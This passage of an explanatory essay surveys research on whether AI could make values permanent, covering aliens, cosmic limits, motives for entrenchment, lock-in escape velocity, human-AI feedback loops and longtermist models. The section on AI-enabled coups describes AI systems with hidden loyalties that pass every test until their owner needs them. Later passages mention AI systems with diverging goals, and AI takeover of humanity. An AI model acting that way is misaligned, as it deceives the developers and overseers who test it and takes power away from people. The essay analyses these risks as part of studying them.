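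The estimate is far from secure. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the theory of hard steps. His model doesn't use that theory and assumes only that self-spreading machines arise at a constant rate per galaxy and travel at a constant speed. If they had been spreading at a tenth of the speed of light since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have reached half the universe by now, even if they arose only about once per million galaxies. Since they evidently haven't transformed our surroundings, they may be extraordinarily rare, in which case they would be less likely to disrupt a very long lock-in. But humans could have evolved only where such machines hadn't reached, so our existence doesn't show that most of the universe is empty.

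Aliens might also be closer than they seem. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand with very little visible effect, which would make an apparently empty sky weaker evidence that no aliens are on the way. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien regions looked only subtly different from empty ones, present observations couldn't show how fast the aliens were spreading. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on a later extension of the model and expect that billions of years will probably pass before anyone from Earth even sees another civilisation.

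Meeting aliens would not necessarily end the lock-in. If settled territory is easy to defend ("Can competition between value systems be stopped?"), each side could keep what it holds, and the aliens would only limit how far the institution's values spread. The institution might still hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, the range Hanson and colleagues expect for each loud civilisation. If settled territory is easy to conquer or destroy, the weaker side could lose everything. An institution that had faced no rival for a billion years, and had perhaps avoided new ideas throughout, might be badly prepared. It might also give up some of its values to compete, as Japan gave up its restrictions on guns.

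In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson concludes that "forever just isn't at issue", because even a power that dominated everyone from Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. If his estimate is right, that is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a much weaker reason not to worry about lock-in, since a billion years of bad government would be a catastrophe whatever followed.

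### Isolation and the end of usable energy

An institution that survived long enough would no longer face a threat from distant aliens. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a prediction by Ord that, about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of the universe will have made it impossible to travel to any but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never meet an outsider again. The expansion would also split a larger empire into clusters that couldn't help or correct one another. This would limit the reach of any one government, but it wouldn't necessarily change any government's values.

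Isolation makes the longest lock-ins much more likely. Suppose an institution has a 50 per cent chance of escaping alien interference for the first 150 billion years. If the danger continued at the same rate, its chance of escaping for a trillion years would be about 1 per cent. If isolation ended the danger after the first 150 billion years, the chance would remain 50 per cent.

Other dangers could affect every galaxy. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that the fate of the universe depends on dark energy, the poorly understood cause of its accelerating expansion, and that most proposed models would eventually end life. In a "big rip", for example, the expansion would eventually tear everything apart. Finnveden and his co-authors know of no such event predicted by standard cosmology, but they note that scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years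 and can't be very confident about the next trillion.

*Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* makes a more speculative argument that the universe will probably decay, more likely than not within 19 billion years. If it lasted too long, random fluctuations in empty space would eventually produce far more observers than evolution had, and nearly all of them would have disordered experiences. Our orderly experiences would then be a remarkable coincidence. If the universe had a half-life of 19 billion years, its chance of lasting a trillion years would be about 1 in 7 quadrillion, and its decay would destroy every copy of the values in every galaxy. But the argument depends on the disputed assumption that people should expect to be typical observers, so it is a weak reason to expect such an early end. Even if it were correct, the chance of decay in the next million years would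 be only about 1 in 27,000.

The last limit is energy. The longest-lived stars should shine for trillions of years, so they could power a lock-in of one trillion years. The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped that life in an ever-expanding universe could survive forever on a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that this is impossible if, as the evidence suggests, a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) drives the expansion. The paper finds eternal conscious life implausible in any universe, though it leaves open some exotic possibilities, such as sending information into a new universe.

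Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a permanent lock-in as one that lasts until the civilisation ends. Running out of energy would end the civilisation, so values that survived until then would count as permanent.

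## Would anyone fix values, and could it happen without a plan?

Even if an institution could preserve its values for as long as it had energy, someone would have to want to build it, unless values can become permanent by accident. The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discusses this only briefly. Much of the evidence comes from past rulers and movements that tried to make their values permanent but lacked the means to succeed for long.

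### Reasons to want permanence

Rulers have often tried to wipe out their opponents' values, and MacAskill's Forethought essay gives several examples. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938.

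These cases are good evidence that people in power will try to entrench their values, but they also show that such attempts often fail. Mary's restoration of Catholicism hardly outlived her. The Church got rid of the Cathars but lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism within two centuries of their disappearance. People in power have found it easier to destroy a rival creed than to preserve their own, but AGI might change that.

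Even a ruler who isn't a fanatic might want to fix their values permanently. Whatever people value, they are more likely to get it if they keep power, and if they give it up, somebody worse might take it. MacAskill suggests that someone who feared a future fascist regime might even think it reckless not to lock in their own values, and that a fascist could reason the same way about liberals and communists.

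This fear could lead people to fix values even if they would prefer to leave the future open. Suppose a group of liberals values an open future that goes well at 100, and fixing today's liberal values at only 80, because that would rule out later improvements. If they see a 30 per cent chance that their enemies will use an open future to impose something worthless forever, leaving it open is worth only 70 to them, so they do better to act first. Their enemies can make the same calculation. The motive grows stronger as permanence becomes easier to achieve, because losing to an opponent who can rule forever is much worse than losing to one who can rule for twenty years.

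Some groups would want to make only one thing permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and lasting protection for individual freedom, which libertarians might want. Others may be so unsure what the future should be like that they only want to secure good conditions for later generations to decide. Even these modest aims could require an extremely stable institution. If a single use of a weapon would end civilisation, the institution enforcing the ban must work without fail for as long as the danger lasts. Whoever controlled that institution could later use it to enforce other rules.

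The most widespread motive may be the wish to stay safe. Transistors send signals far faster than neurons do, so AGI might greatly speed up research, politics, wars and shifts of power. If history ran fifty times as fast, a person with forty years left to live would live through the equivalent of two thousand years. Few governments have lasted that long. People who cared only about surviving and keeping their influence for the rest of their lives might therefore need institutions much more stable than any today. They might set up central enforcement of treaties, for example, or constant checks on essential AI systems. Once these were in place, making them last much longer might take few extra resources.

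MacAskill adds that surveillance meant to stop people from making biological weapons would also help rulers stay in power. If AGI led to a cure for ageing, those rulers would have a selfish reason to stay in power for centuries, since they would live to benefit from it.

### Reasons to hold back

Stability could cost a lot, but a rich enough society might hardly notice. If protecting a constitution cost $10 trillion a year, it would take almost a tenth of the world's present output but less than a thousandth of the output of an economy a hundred times as large. The cost might grow with the economy, because there would be more to watch. Still, people who already had everything they wanted for themselves would give up little by paying it. People who want there to be ever more of something, such as happy beings, and who care about the far future as much as the present would have even more reason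 to pay. Most of the resources they hope to use are in space and will become available only later.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the difficulty of agreeing with other powerful groups is a much larger obstacle than cost. AI systems might help rivals make and keep a compromise ("Can competition between value systems be stopped?"), but the rivals would first have to want one.

People may also want to remain free to change their minds, so perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goal they could never alter. This wish gives some protection against unchangeable laws, but not much against rulers who can't be removed. A ruler who refuses to bind himself to a constitution can still stop everyone else from replacing him, and he has to keep his power if he wants to act on any new opinion he forms.

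People could also fix their values gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that is reluctant to fix its values but makes society stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years of thought, its members grow more confident, until they are very unlikely ever to change course. There might be no particular moment at which their values locked in. If all of humanity took part, this would resemble the "long reflection" that Ord discusses, a period of safety in which people work out what they value before they do anything irreversible. A small ruling group could go through the same process without consulting anyone else.

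### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that is secure for only a short time might still become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule at the beginning, as long as they kept power until somebody developed it.

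Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If that risk is p₁ in the first term, p₂ in the next and so on, the chance that the leaders never lose power is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

The leaders have some chance of ruling forever only if the risks of losing power in each term add up to a finite number. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first term and halves in every later one, the total is 20 per cent, and they have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling forever. They are certain to lose power eventually if the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, or if it falls too slowly, for example if it is 10 per cent divided by the number of the term.

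Since each term is twice as long as the one before, seventeen terms would last about 1.3 million years.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every term (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3%, …) | 70% | 0 |
| 10% in every term | 17% | 0 |
| 10% in every ten years | Practically 0 | 0 |

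That the leaders would eventually fail may not be much comfort. At a constant 10 per cent risk of losing power per term, they would still have a one in six chance of ruling for more than a million years. But this is only because each term is twice as long as the last. Keeping the same risk over twice as many years halves the risk per year, so MacAskill's doubling terms already assume that the leaders' hold on power becomes much more secure with time. If they ran a 10 per cent risk every ten years instead, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

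Sandberg's finding that dictators are less likely to lose power after their first few years gives the assumption some support. Their risk later rises again, partly because they age, and AGI might remove that rise. Other risks may be harder for the leaders to reduce, such as a hidden flaw in every copy of their AI systems, and even one risk that never fell would eventually end their rule.

MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI may arrive within a few years or decades. He suggests that America's founders may turn out to have done it. Their constitution has kept some liberal values alive, in a modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States developed superintelligence first and AI systems then enforced institutions with those values, the founders would have influenced the far future in a direction they would have liked. This is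 possible, but unlike the leaders in his example, the founders didn't use each secure period to obtain a longer one. Their values would have survived long enough, partly by luck, for someone else to make them permanent.

### Seizing power with AI

Disagreement would be less of an obstacle if a few people could take control without anyone else's consent. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to use such systems in a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

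One danger is that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Today, a president who orders the army to close parliament needs thousands of people to obey, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. Machines that obeyed only the president would do neither. AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A developer might train a system to serve him while it appeared to work for the government, and it might pass every test until he needed it. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities, perhaps because a company kept its best system for internal use.

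These dangers call for different safeguards. A court can forbid the army to use robots that answer only to the president, but it can't act against a loyalty that nobody has detected. Sharing access more widely might prevent a monopoly on dangerous abilities and still leave secret loyalties in place.

A coup wouldn't necessarily lead to lock-in, because the new rulers might still have powerful rivals abroad. But it would give them a chance to begin extending their rule, with forces unlikely to turn against them. MacAskill worries particularly about what these rulers would be like, because he thinks dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do something extremely bad with permanent power. The new rulers might also lose that power to their own AI systems. A plotter who replaced human soldiers and officials with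 AI would have few people left to check those systems, and if the systems' goals differed from his, their values might be the ones that lasted.

### Values that settle by default

Values might also stop changing without a coup or other deliberate attempt to fix them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could happen if four developments coincided: technological maturity, an end to human ageing, a cheap and reliable way to give AI systems any goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. They consider this combination "not very unlikely".

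If each development independently had a 60 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all four would be about 13 per cent. The combination is probably more likely than that, because rapid progress in AI could bring about several of them. Even if all four occurred, people could still change their minds. An ageless population with perfectly loyal AI systems might argue about ethics for ten thousand years and reach conclusions that nobody now expects. The four developments would remove many of the outside pressures that change values, but values would settle only if people also stopped revising them for their own reasons.

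People might also determine who holds power in the long run while deciding something else. In one of MacAskill's examples, officials who allocate easily defended star systems may not care whether their procedure leaves some groups permanently more powerful than others.

### Feedback between people and AI systems

People's values might become less diverse much sooner, because people and AI systems learn from each other. Developers train language models on what people write. People then ask the models for advice, and what they write afterwards helps train the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and it studies something much smaller in scale than control of the far future.

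In the paper's mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes imprecise measurements and tells the adviser what they believe. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat this result as independent evidence even though it already includes their beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then uses their overconfident beliefs in its next estimate.

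Let λ₁ be how much the adviser trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the adviser. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of the old evidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

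With a hundred people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population wouldn't necessarily pass the threshold. The people in the model also never realise that the adviser is repeating what they told it. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions would both work against the loop, and the researchers leave open whether the loop would be stronger.

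They also simulated the loop with a hundred agents and an expert, all played by the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, and repeatedly consulted the expert, which formed its views by reading theirs. Their average opinion on whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring began near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds their opinions were close together around 0.9. The agents converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. This is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert, and the agents received no new facts.

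The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website other than OpenAI's. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 when the concepts are all unrelated and 0 when they are identical. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

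If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should worsen when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The results were mixed:

- Diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three changes of version in the data. For one of these changes, most of the alternative measures gave no clear result.
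- Among the most active 1 per cent of users, with controls for who they were and for other influences, changes of version reduced diversity on all six measures, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their measure also tracks what people write about, which may differ from what they believe. For example, someone arguing for abortion and someone arguing against it will mention many of the same concepts.

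The data may be unrepresentative too. Qiu and colleagues assumed that WildChat's users were roughly like other users of OpenAI's models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat has far too many highly proficient users and many requests that look automated. They also found that Copilot users as a group changed much more than individual users did. For example, simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent of Copilot tasks in six months, but such changes came mainly from new users with different habits.

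New users could also have caused some of the trends in WildChat. Qiu and colleagues checked for this by analyzing individual users, but their results are weakest there. A gradual change in who the users are is a less likely explanation for a sudden change in a trend when a new version appears, unless the new version attracted different people. Hicke and Tomlinson studied what people used AI for, not their opinions, so their work doesn't show that people's values stayed the same.

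Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned a related claim, that language models produce very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they re-examined a report that the models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, and they found no such pattern. The earlier researchers had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so some of the similarity they found came from answering the same question. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that models lack diversity, but they don't claim that models are diverse.

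*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the feedback loop "genuinely unknown". They depend on, among other things, how many companies provide the models, how similar and how personalised the models' answers are, and how closely people follow the advice. Even a strong loop wouldn't make values permanent by itself, because people could notice it and train models differently. The loop would matter more if it had narrowed people's values before something else made them permanent.

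### How likely do the experts think it is?

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, will shrink by about a third this century. This is easily confused with a one in three chance of lock-in, but the variance could shrink that much in other ways. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds. The variance would shrink by a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise changed nothing. It would also shrink by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer was certain to put the chance of a good future at either 79 or 21 per cent, an important change that would still leave a great deal undecided.

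MacAskill bases his figure on the judgement that AGI will probably arrive this century and will more likely than not lead to explosive growth in technology and industry. He also thinks it fairly likely that this growth would concentrate power and that some of the people who held it would try to keep it. For example, if AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, explosive growth a 60 per cent chance of following, and a permanent settlement a 60 per cent chance after that, the chance of all three is 32 per cent. If the last chance is only 15 per cent, the result is 8 per cent. History is a poor guide to the chance of a permanent settlement because nobody has had the means to create one before.

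MacAskill cited Metaculus, a forecasting website, as a rough guide to when AGI might arrive. In 2025 it put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Even if AGI arrived in 2045, more than half the century would remain, so uncertainty about the date should affect his estimate less than doubts about what people would do with AGI.

Hanson's doubts are mostly about takeover. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a power with stable values would have to conquer the world, and that MacAskill's 2022 book offers only one scenario that comes close to explaining how. In that scenario, which comes from Bostrom, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson considers this unlikely and thinks MacAskill is much too confident about it. The objection is weaker against MacAskill's later essay, where a country or coalition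 could build its lead over several years and extend its rule step by step. But if no one gained a large lead, rivals would remain, and the risk of losing power might never fall fast enough for anyone to keep it indefinitely.

Karnofsky also thought that competition between societies might prevent lock-in, even though he expected technology to greatly weaken other causes of change, such as ageing and natural events. In 2021 he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written one, but it is mainly about whether lock-in is feasible, so it does much less to show that lock-in is likely.

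Tomasik suspects that values will drift almost beyond recognition before anything fixes them. How far they drift depends partly on how long they remain open to change. If the chance of lock-in were 1 per cent per century, values would have an even chance of remaining open for about 6,900 years, but that period would fall to about 170 years if the chance were one in three per century.

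## What permanence does to the value of acting now

If values will drift a long way before anything fixes them, people who try to improve them today may be wasting their effort. People who raise this "washing-out" objection argue that the effects of nearly everything people do now will fade, but they often make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should help humanity survive and leave the quality of that future to whoever lives in it. Lock-in matters to this argument because it might make a change in values as lasting as extinction.

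### A model of fading

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers people who try to make a "persistent difference". They hope to put the world into a lasting better state, such as one with constitutional protection for some right, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. The benefit continues only while the better state survives and the worse one would have persisted without their action. If campaigners win legal rights for digital minds that would have come fifty years later anyway, they have gained only fifty years of those rights, even if the law survives for a million years.

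Tarsney models fading with what he calls exogenous nullifying events, after which the world is the same whether or not the original effort succeeded. For example, a later government might repeal the campaigners' law, or might have passed it anyway if the campaigners had failed. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), and the difference lasts 1/r years on average. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the average is 100 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 22,000.

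Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that lock-in is about to happen and will cut r to one in a million. The expected duration becomes

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years.

About 99 per cent of this comes from the unlikely case. Averaging the two rates would again be a mistake, since it gives only 101 years. Tarsney notes that uncertainty about r works like a rate that falls over time, because a difference that has already lasted a long time probably fades slowly. In this example, if the difference lasted a thousand years, an observer could be more than 99 per cent sure that lock-in had occurred.

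The calculation assumes that lock-in would come immediately. If it came later, the difference would first have to survive at the old rate.

| Years until the possible lock-in | Chance that the difference survives until then | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,100 years |
| 50 | 61% | 6,200 years |
| 200 | 14% | 1,450 years |
| 500 | 0.7% | 170 years |

A 1 per cent chance of lock-in within a few decades makes reform today far more valuable, but the same chance five centuries from now adds little. Reform gains this extra value only if the lock-in preserves what the reformers changed. If a permanent constitution left tax rates to the voters, the effects of a campaign about tax rates would still fade.

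Effects can also become unpredictable without disappearing. Tarsney thinks that ignorance limits people's influence more than weakness does. An ordinary person who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) represents ignorance by a discount rate. It assumes that long-run trends are a useful guide only until the world leaves its current "epistemic regime", perhaps through a nuclear war. Later effects get less weight because they are more likely to come after that point, when nobody can forecast them. With a 2 per cent chance of leaving each year, an effect a century from now would get about 13 per cent of its full weight.

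Lock-in would presumably also count as leaving the current regime. The two approaches could therefore treat it in opposite ways. One might treat it as making an effect last a million years, and the other as the point after which nobody can predict the effect. Which treatment is right depends on whether people can predict what would become permanent.

### Small chances of vast stakes

A result that depends almost entirely on a 1 per cent chance may look suspicious. Tarsney's own example depends on much smaller chances. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, an estimate he considers very pessimistic. He counts only the benefits of this reduction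 that come after those thousand years. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk relative to a value of 1 for the health programmes.

| Nullifying events per year | If humanity settles other star systems | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

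The rate r matters so much in the space scenario because the volume that settlers can reach grows with the cube of time. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in r makes reducing extinction risk about 10,000 times as valuable. Reducing that risk is the better option if r is below about 1 in 7,400 with space settlement, but without settlement r must be below about 1 in 83 million.

Tarsney treats r as uncertain, but argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of large-scale space settlement below one in a thousand. He says the same of the chance that, if settlement happens, r is one in a million or less. Even at those minimum chances, reducing extinction risk is at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. Nearly all of that value comes from the case where settlement happens and r is that low, to which he assigns a probability of only one in a million.

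Many people think expected value gives bad advice in such cases, which philosophers call Pascalian. Tarsney suggests a test for the problem: how much probability would someone have to ignore, starting with the most extreme outcomes, before the other option looked better? On his pessimistic assumptions, that amount might be one part in a billion billion or less. On more hopeful but still reasonable ones, it might be one part in 100 million or more. Philosophers don't agree on how to amend expected value, so it's unclear whether either figure should worry anyone.

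Applied to lock-in, the objection is about two chances, that lock-in happens this century and that a particular actor changes what gets locked in. The first may not be small ("Would anyone fix values, and could it happen without a plan?"), and even 1 per cent is far above the level at which people normally ignore a danger. The second is tiny for one donor, but so is the chance that one vote decides a national election. It is larger for a government or a large movement, so the objection is much weaker against them. If lock-in had a 1 per cent chance of happening and a country had a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, the country would be acting on odds of 1 in 100,000, as safety regulators routinely do.

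### Unknown sign

The model measures how long an effect lasts, not whether it is good. Suppose an action has a chance q of improving matters and otherwise makes them worse by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 2q − 1 times what it would be if the improvement were certain. Over 10,100 years, someone with a 51 per cent chance of being right can expect the equivalent of about 200 good years. At 49 per cent, the expected result is a loss of the same size, and at 50 per cent it is zero. Permanence makes an action more important only if people have some idea whether it will help or harm, and it also makes their mistakes more harmful.

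The long-run effects of some actions are easier to judge than those of others. It seems fairly safe to say that stopping a cruel person from taking over the world would be good in the long run. The effects of ending ageing are much harder to judge, because it would keep bad rulers in power but might also give people time to learn from their mistakes.

Tarsney raises a similar doubt about the value of survival. A civilisation might last for billions of years but move back and forth between good and bad institutions, so that its expected value was close to zero. He finds this unlikely, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. That is a fair reply to the claim that the value is zero, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the good or the bad would be greater. Such a person might refuse to assign precise probabilities to the far future, and Tarsney accepts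 that the case for acting on long-run effects may then be harder to make.

Lock-in would stop a civilisation from drifting between good and bad. The civilisation would stay good or stay bad, so its average over time would no longer be a mixture of the two. Anyone who doubts the value of survival because of this drift should probably care more about which values become permanent.

### Events that nobody can steer

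A moment can settle the far future without giving anyone alive a useful opportunity. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of human history but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill calls that time "pivotal" but not "influential". By influence he means how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, given what she can know. Influence depends on having the opportunity, not on taking it, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential even if she had kept quiet.

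Influence also differs between people living at the same time. As MacAskill points out, a poor farmer in the Central African Republic can't do much about the far future, however good the opportunities are for others. An engineer who trains the first AGI might have a great deal of influence over the far future, while a voter in a country with no AI industry might have almost none, even if she knows exactly what is happening.

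The worked example leaves out the chance that an attempt succeeds. It gives the expected duration of a difference that somebody has already made, so the value of an attempt is that figure multiplied by the chance of success. If lock-in became a thousand times as likely, but only because a secretive government was about to impose it, outsiders' chance of success might fall by more than a thousandfold. Evidence that lock-in is coming is therefore a reason to look for ways to affect it, but it doesn't guarantee that there are any.

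### Is extinction a special case?

The benefits of preventing extinction can also fade over time. If later dangers gave civilisation a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, saving it today would add a hundred years on average. The view that preventing extinction is especially valuable therefore assumes that humanity will become much safer after the present dangers have passed. Carl Sagan called such a temporary dangerous stage "the time of perils", and Tarsney regards the idea as plausible but highly speculative. He notes that a century ago people could hardly have imagined most of the risks that now worry us, so future technology may bring new ones.

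MacAskill's Forethought essay gives another reason to think human extinction would matter less in the long term than it seems to, because another civilisation might replace ours. He thinks that if humans died out, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances are one half, the probability that the region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Preventing human extinction would then have about 75 per cent less long-term value than it appears to, as long as the replacements were as good as we are.

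That condition matters a great deal. If an average replacement would be worth k times as much as human civilisation, the value of preventing extinction is 1 − 0.75k. With k at one half, the loss is only 37.5 per cent. With k above four thirds, human survival would make the long-term future worse. Nobody knows k. MacAskill suggests treating the replacements as equally good mainly because the objection he is answering assumes such things are unpredictable. So even the case for preventing extinction relies on a view of what other civilisations would value.

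The same is true of AI takeover, and more directly. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably then build their own civilisation. Someone who opposes this for the sake of the far future must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about values. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers believe this. But he sees no strong reason for them to feel able to make that judgement but refuse to say whether the far future would be better under American or Chinese domination.

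People can oppose a takeover because it might kill everyone now alive, which requires no view about the far future. They might also think that any two human futures are more alike than a human future and an AI one. MacAskill replies that human futures probably differ enormously in value too. He may be right, but it can still be hard to tell which of two very different futures is better. A patient can be sure that either of two surgeons would do better than an untrained person without knowing which surgeon is better. His argument makes it hard to dismiss all comparisons between values as hopeless, but each one still needs its own evidence.

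### How much there is to gain

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, which he calls Surviving, from how good the future will be if we avoid one, which he calls Flourishing. For illustration, he puts the first at 80 per cent and the second at 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making surviving futures as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as making survival certain.

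These numbers depend on MacAskill's pessimism about how well survivors will choose. If careful reflection would lead almost anyone to good values, as in picture C, survivors might achieve 95 per cent of the best future's value without help. Making survival certain would then add 19 percentage points, and perfecting the future only 4. People who expect convergence on good values are therefore right to put survival first.

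People who don't expect lock-in have other reasons to prioritize survival. Tarsney suspects that r, the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effect, is higher for changing values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. This argument is strong if history continues much as before, but weaker if lock-in is close, because permanent institutions would make both reform and the failure to reform hard to reverse.

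Survival also keeps other possibilities open, because people who survive can still discover better values. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose view *Are we living at the hinge of history?* examines, wrote that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history". Almost everyone can agree that they want to survive, whereas campaigns to change values tend to set people against one another. MacAskill thinks this agreement also weakens the case for putting survival first, because nearly everybody already has a selfish reason to avoid catastrophe. He therefore expects the wider world to neglect survival less than the quality of the long-term future. He adds that a world in need of rescue is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average even if it is rescued.

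MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his own position. Even if one problem is 36 times as large as another, working on it does less good if the same effort solves less than a thirty-sixth as large a share of it. People know how to deflect an asteroid or monitor dangerous pathogens, but it is much less clear how to improve a civilisation's values a million years from now. For this reason, he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance, and isn't confident that Flourishing should come first.

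### Spend now or save

People who agree about what matters most may still disagree about when to act. MacAskill's 2020 paper gives the case for waiting. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of the world's wealth also grows about sevenfold. A delay of two centuries uses up almost none of a future that might last billions of years, so people who want to improve that future have a reason to invest and let their successors spend the money.

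Future people may also know more than today's donors. Suppose a donor has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well, and someone in the future would have an 80 per cent chance. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to pass the decision on. MacAskill imagines an educated European in 1600, who would have believed that witches summon storms, accepted slavery and known nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. We would want that person to have left the money for us to spend, and people in 2400 may feel the same way about us.

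Waiting would be a mistake if the present offered unusually good opportunities. MacAskill argued in 2020 that it probably doesn't, partly because so many people may live in the future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people, it is still just 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 10 per cent would require evidence about 10 million times as likely if the person is among the most influential as if they are not, and the arguments about AI are informal and largely untested.

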